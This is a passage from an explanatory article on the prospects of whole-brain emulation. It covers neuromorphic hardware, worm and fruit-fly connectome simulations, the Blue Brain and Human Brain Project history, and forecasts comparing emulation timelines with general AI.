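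Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey's neuron count to that of a macaque. Each Darwin Monkey chip supports 2.35 million neurons and just over 100 million synapses, which allows an average of only about 43 synapses per neuron. The machine in Dresden is more flexible because its cores are programmable. It has over five million of them, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Its target of 5 billion neurons, from NEST Conference's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), is an expected capacity, not a result from a run.

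### Why GPUs are still ahead

Neuromorphic chips work best when most neurons are silent, but most AI models rely on large, dense matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. Intel's best efficiency figure for Hala Point comes from a network fed random noise, with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its units active at a time. Developers would have to redesign their models to get the same benefit. They would also need many chips, since two H100s can hold more 8-bit parameters than Hala Point's 1,152 chips can hold synapses.

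The energy used per spike can also be misleading. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) cites 23.6 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) per spike for Loihi, but also about one watt of overhead for the rest of the system. The spikes would use more energy than the overhead only if there were more than 42 billion per second. The fly's brain would produce fewer than 6 million per second even if every neuron fired 40 times per second.

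Setting up the hardware can also use a lot of energy. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single SpiNNaker2 chip ran a network faster and with less energy than a consumer processor or GPU. But communicating with the chip and loading the network took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the other machines. This matters much more for a scientist who keeps changing the model than for a robot that runs the same network all day.

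Neuroscientists change their models often, so they need hardware that doesn't limit the number of inputs, the precision of the synapses or the type of neuron. GPUs give them most of this freedom. The AI industry's spending also pays for new GPUs and software that the small market for brain simulators could not support.

GPUs may lose some of their advantage as researchers measure more connectomes. Wang and colleagues note that GPUs work best when a model's neurons and connections are fairly uniform, as they are in most large simulations today. Real wiring is much less regular, and neuromorphic chips should handle it better. But these chips will also need enough memory for synapses that change with learning, and the fly's brain fitted on 12 chips only because its synapses were fixed.

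## What does simulating a brain require besides computing power?

To simulate a particular brain faithfully, researchers need to know how its neurons connect, how strong each connection is, which chemicals alter the circuits and how the circuits change with experience. They also need recordings to check the model against and usually a body for it to control. Nobody has all of this for any animal, not even for a worm whose 300 or so neurons a home computer could easily simulate. Recent projections put the simulation of a human brain no earlier than the mid-2040s.

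### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, each of which biologists can identify in every individual, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009). John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the mapping took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope pictures. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly from one cell to the next.

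Computing power stopped being an obstacle to simulating the nematode worm's brain long ago. Schons estimates that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't learn or find its way to food.

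The main difficulty is that a connectome shows where the synapses are, but often not whether each one excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to change their voltage gradually instead of firing spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the worm's wiring explains about how signals travel between its neurons. They genetically modified worms so that they could activate one neuron with a pulse of light and use a microscope to record calcium in the others, which rises when a neuron is active. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably.

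They then calculated the responses expected from the connectome. These matched the measurements less well than guessing the average response every time. The match improved when they chose the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, but it was still poor. Some of the mismatch may come from their simple model or from immobilising the worms.

Some of the mismatch between the connectome and neural activity comes from signals that don't travel through synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells, and some of these act in less than a second. Neural activity in mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release matched the connectome somewhat better. Biologists have identified 461 pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes these signals.

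The best recent models are partial successes. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail, and 96 muscles. Its developers adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a smaller circuit that controls crawling. In the simulation, this circuit favours forward movement, as earlier research had found.

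### Flies built from their wiring diagrams

Simulations based on wiring alone have gone further in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons of a fly's brain. They set the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses. They fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that the taste of sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. However, most of the simulated brain stayed inactive, and the simulation did not include flying, courtship or learning.

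Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals to the muscles. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues kept Shiu's settings and tested 15 pathways with known functions (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). A pathway passed if it produced the expected response with the real connections but not with shuffled ones. Seven passed, but two of these control steering and would turn the simulated fly in the opposite direction from a real fly.

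Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input. The failures helped to show what the connectome lacks. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but it has only 13 chemical synapses with the motor neuron for jumping. In a living fly, gap junctions carry much of the signal, and the connectome doesn't record them. The pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

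The simulated sense of smell was also wrong. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, but in the model it activated 68 per cent. Minnick and colleagues could correct this by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength, but they knew to do so only because other researchers had measured the share in real flies.

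In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) put the connectomes of a female and a male fly into simulated bodies. Both flies extended the proboscis when they tasted sugar, and their legs resisted a push. The male also produced a take-off signal when an object loomed towards it. But neither could walk on six legs, and in free flight they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flying, which the connectomes could then steer.

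### When the body does the work

Such controllers make it hard to tell what the wiring contributes. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it moving around a virtual world. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that Eon had used reinforcement learning to connect a fly's brain to a simulated body. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a worm's connectome could make a fly's body walk if they trained the link between the two in a similar way.

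A simulated fly's walking is therefore poor evidence that its connectome is doing what a fly's brain does. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

Minnick and colleagues used fixed rules instead of training. Their fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18 per cent when they shuffled its connections. But one rule calculated the fly's turns directly from the difference in odour between left and right, and the connectome supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was.

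Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and gave every network the same number. On average, the fly with intact wiring then reached 23.5 of 32 sources, the one with shuffled wiring reached 22.9, and one without its centre for odour memory reached 24.8. Minnick and colleagues had found something similar and acknowledged that their results don't show the connectome computes the turn. The results do suggest that this fly's wiring makes an odour attractive, which is a much smaller achievement than navigation.

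A brain simulation needs a body, because an animal's movements change what it senses next. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, without letting it respond to its senses, it reached 2 per cent of the sources instead of 94. The body also affects how well a simulation seems to perform. Muñoz Arias found that, with the same connectome, walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on the simulated muscles or motors.

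### Rules of learning

A connectome records a brain's connections at a single moment, but synapses can strengthen or weaken within seconds and appear or disappear over days. A model with fixed synapses might therefore respond correctly only for a while.

Minnick and colleagues added one learning rule to their simulated fly. When an odour came with a punishment signal, the active synapses leaving the Kenyon cells became weaker. After training, none of the 20 flies reached the odour. But punishment without odour had the same effect, because most Kenyon cells fired constantly. Only the version with the corrected sense of smell learned to associate the odour with the punishment. A good learning rule can therefore give the wrong result if the neural activity it works on is wrong.

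The rules for how synapses change are hard to find for a whole brain. The microscopes that can map every synapse need dead tissue, so nobody can map a brain, let the animal learn something and map the same brain again. Researchers can watch individual synapses change in living tissue, but they don't know how well the rules they find there apply across a brain over weeks or years.

### Why many models fit the same recordings

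One might hope to get the missing numbers by recording a brain's activity and adjusting the model until it matches. But very different models can match the same recording. Suppose that neurons A and B both send signals to C, that they always fire together, and that C's voltage then rises by 6 units:

strength of A + strength of B = 6

The strengths of A's and B's connections to C could be 3 and 3, or 5 and 1, or 8 and −2, in which case B inhibits C. Recording the three neurons for longer doesn't help if A and B keep firing together. Stimulating A alone does help, because C's response then shows the strength of A's connection. Neurons in a real brain often fire together, and many of the neurons that influence them aren't recorded.

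A model can therefore predict activity well for the wrong reasons and fail in a new situation, so The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes stimulating the worm's neurons one by one, or in sets, and measuring how all the others respond.

A connectome reduces the measurements needed by ruling out most direct connections. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01 per cent of these share a synapse, leaving about 2 million connections to measure. The worm's neuropeptides suggest that some pairs without synapses matter too.

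Ideally, the recordings and the connectome come from the same animal, because even in *C. elegans*, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project has cost over $10 million since 2019.

### How fast the data are growing

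In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five neurons 200 times a second. Microscopes can now sample a million neurons about 20 times a second. (Schons describes this as a 1,000-fold increase, but his figures multiply to a 20,000-fold one.)

| | 1980s | Recent | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recording | 1,000 samples per second | 20 million samples per second | 20,000-fold | 2.8 years |
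| Cost per reconstructed neuron | $16,500 | about $100 | 165-fold cheaper | 5.3 years |
| Transistors per chip, at Moore's two-year rate | | | millionfold in 40 years | 2 years |

Neural recording has improved somewhat more slowly than chips, and connectome mapping much more slowly. Sampling every neuron in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would require another 700-fold increase in recording capacity, which would take about 26 years at the past rate. Doing the same for a human brain would take about 55 years.

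Even these figures may be optimistic, because light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage it. No one has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording single neurons across a mammal's whole brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply this to larger animals.

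Connectome mapping has better prospects because it uses dead tissue, so it doesn't have to be done quickly. Most of the cost comes from having people correct mistakes made by software that traces neurons through images of the tissue. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron, which has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that these corrections would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse connectome. Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system that reduces the correction work about 80-fold.

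Researchers can also use a polymer to swell brain tissue to about twenty times its size, which makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can then stain particular proteins to help identify each synapse's type. Largely because of these advances, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could now take five years and cost about $100 million. More computing therefore helps brain simulation in one way, by improving the AI that makes the maps cheaper.

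A human connectome is still far off. To map 86 billion neurons for about $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to one cent per neuron, one ten-thousandth of what they now pay for small animals. If the cost kept falling at its average rate since the 1980s, that would take about 70 years.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain project in 2005 without waiting for complete data. The project combined the available measurements with general rules about how neurons connect and used a supercomputer to fill in the missing data. In 2009, Markram told a TED conference that he could build a human brain within ten years.

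*Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009), a blog post written that week, checked this date against Moore's law. Blue Brain was simulating about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex on a machine with 10,000 processors. For 100 billion neurons, it would need 10 million such machines:

log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23.3 doublings

23.3 × 1.5 years ≈ 35 years

This gives a date of about 2044. Markram's date would have required computing power to double every five months. The post treated hardware as the biggest obstacle, but John Horgan wrote in Scientific American that neuroscientists didn't know how the brain encodes information, and that it may use many codes that change with experience.

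In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, led by Markram, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project's best-known goal was to simulate a human brain. In July 2014, just after its leaders had removed much of the research on cognition from the core programme, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its management and narrow aims and threatened a boycott. Some critics, including the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, thought it was far too early for a large-scale simulation of the human brain.

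Markram and his colleagues answered that neuroscience already produced a huge number of findings that nobody was putting together. They saw the project mainly as a way to build shared computing tools, and argued that a model could predict missing data and show which experiments to do next. The fly simulations partly support them, since the failed escape pathway pointed to missing gap junctions. But the fly researchers started with a measured connectome and knew how a real fly behaves, so they could recognise a failure.

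A mediation report in 2015 largely supported the critics, and the project replaced the small executive group that Markram had led. It then concentrated on tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain in the sense Markram had promised. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform and neuromorphic computers. It had also supported models of individual patients' brains, which doctors have tested for planning epilepsy surgery.

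Blue Brain's main model, published in 2015, simulated about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a rat's cortex. Markram's team placed the synapses using rules about where neurons' branches come close together, because no one had mapped the real ones. The model reproduced several laboratory findings that the team hadn't fitted it to. A later version had 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The project closed at the end of 2024.

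Markram's ten-year forecast clearly failed, but we can't tell from this whether enough hardware would have made it come true, because computers in 2019 were also far too slow to simulate a human brain at his level of detail. The worm is a better test, because researchers have had more than enough computing power for decades and still can't emulate it.

### Projected dates and costs

Newer forecasts take the data into account. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, extrapolated trends in supercomputers, the classification of cell types, connectome mapping and recordings of brain activity. Schons based his estimates on similar trends and on conversations with experts:

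| Brain | Igarashi: simulation at the level of cells | Schons: convincing emulation | Schons: cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons (fly or young fish) | | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | around 2034 | 2030s | about $1 billion |
| Marmoset | around 2044 | | |
| Human | later than 2044 | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

The two sets of dates are close, but they are for different achievements. Igarashi's simulation would include a brain's cells, while Schons wants a model that behaves like the animal. Schons calls his figures for mice and humans optimistic. He says either model could easily cost ten times as much, and that a mouse model could take ten more years and a human one 20 to 50 more. He also says the later dates depend on succeeding with a small brain first.

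His budget of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human brain emulation looks low even by his own figures, since he expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. Meeting that budget would require much cheaper mapping. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) is similarly hopeful about small animals, expecting that emulating their brains could be possible within several years, but says only that human emulation might happen in our lifetime.

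### Could emulation come before general AI?

Human brain emulation will probably not arrive before human-level AI, if these dates are roughly right. Most forecasts of human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. AI also has far more people and money behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons started working on the subject partly because he hoped emulation could make AI safer, but he says he is now less certain that it could, given how fast AI is developing.

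More money could make brain emulation possible sooner. Companies and investors spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so even Schons's higher estimates for a human brain are affordable in principle. A large budget would help most with scanning, because many microscopes can work at once. The Wellcome Trust's plan for scanning a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is over 2,000 times as large, so the same method would take more than 200,000 microscope-years. Faster light microscopes could greatly reduce that time.

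Money helps less when each experiment depends on the one before. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers discover afterwards that they needed to measure another protein, they have to start again with a different brain. They would want to succeed with a mouse before trying a human, and would have to watch the emulated mouse long enough to see whether it learns normally.

AI could also speed up the research, as it already has with tracing neurons. Schons doubts that this will shorten the whole process dramatically, because tissue takes time to prepare and many steps must be done in order. An AI that could plan and run most of the neuroscience would already be close to general AI, so its help would probably come too late for emulation to arrive before general AI. Emulation has a better chance of coming first if AI progress stalls, or if governments hold it back for decades while neuroscience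 continues.
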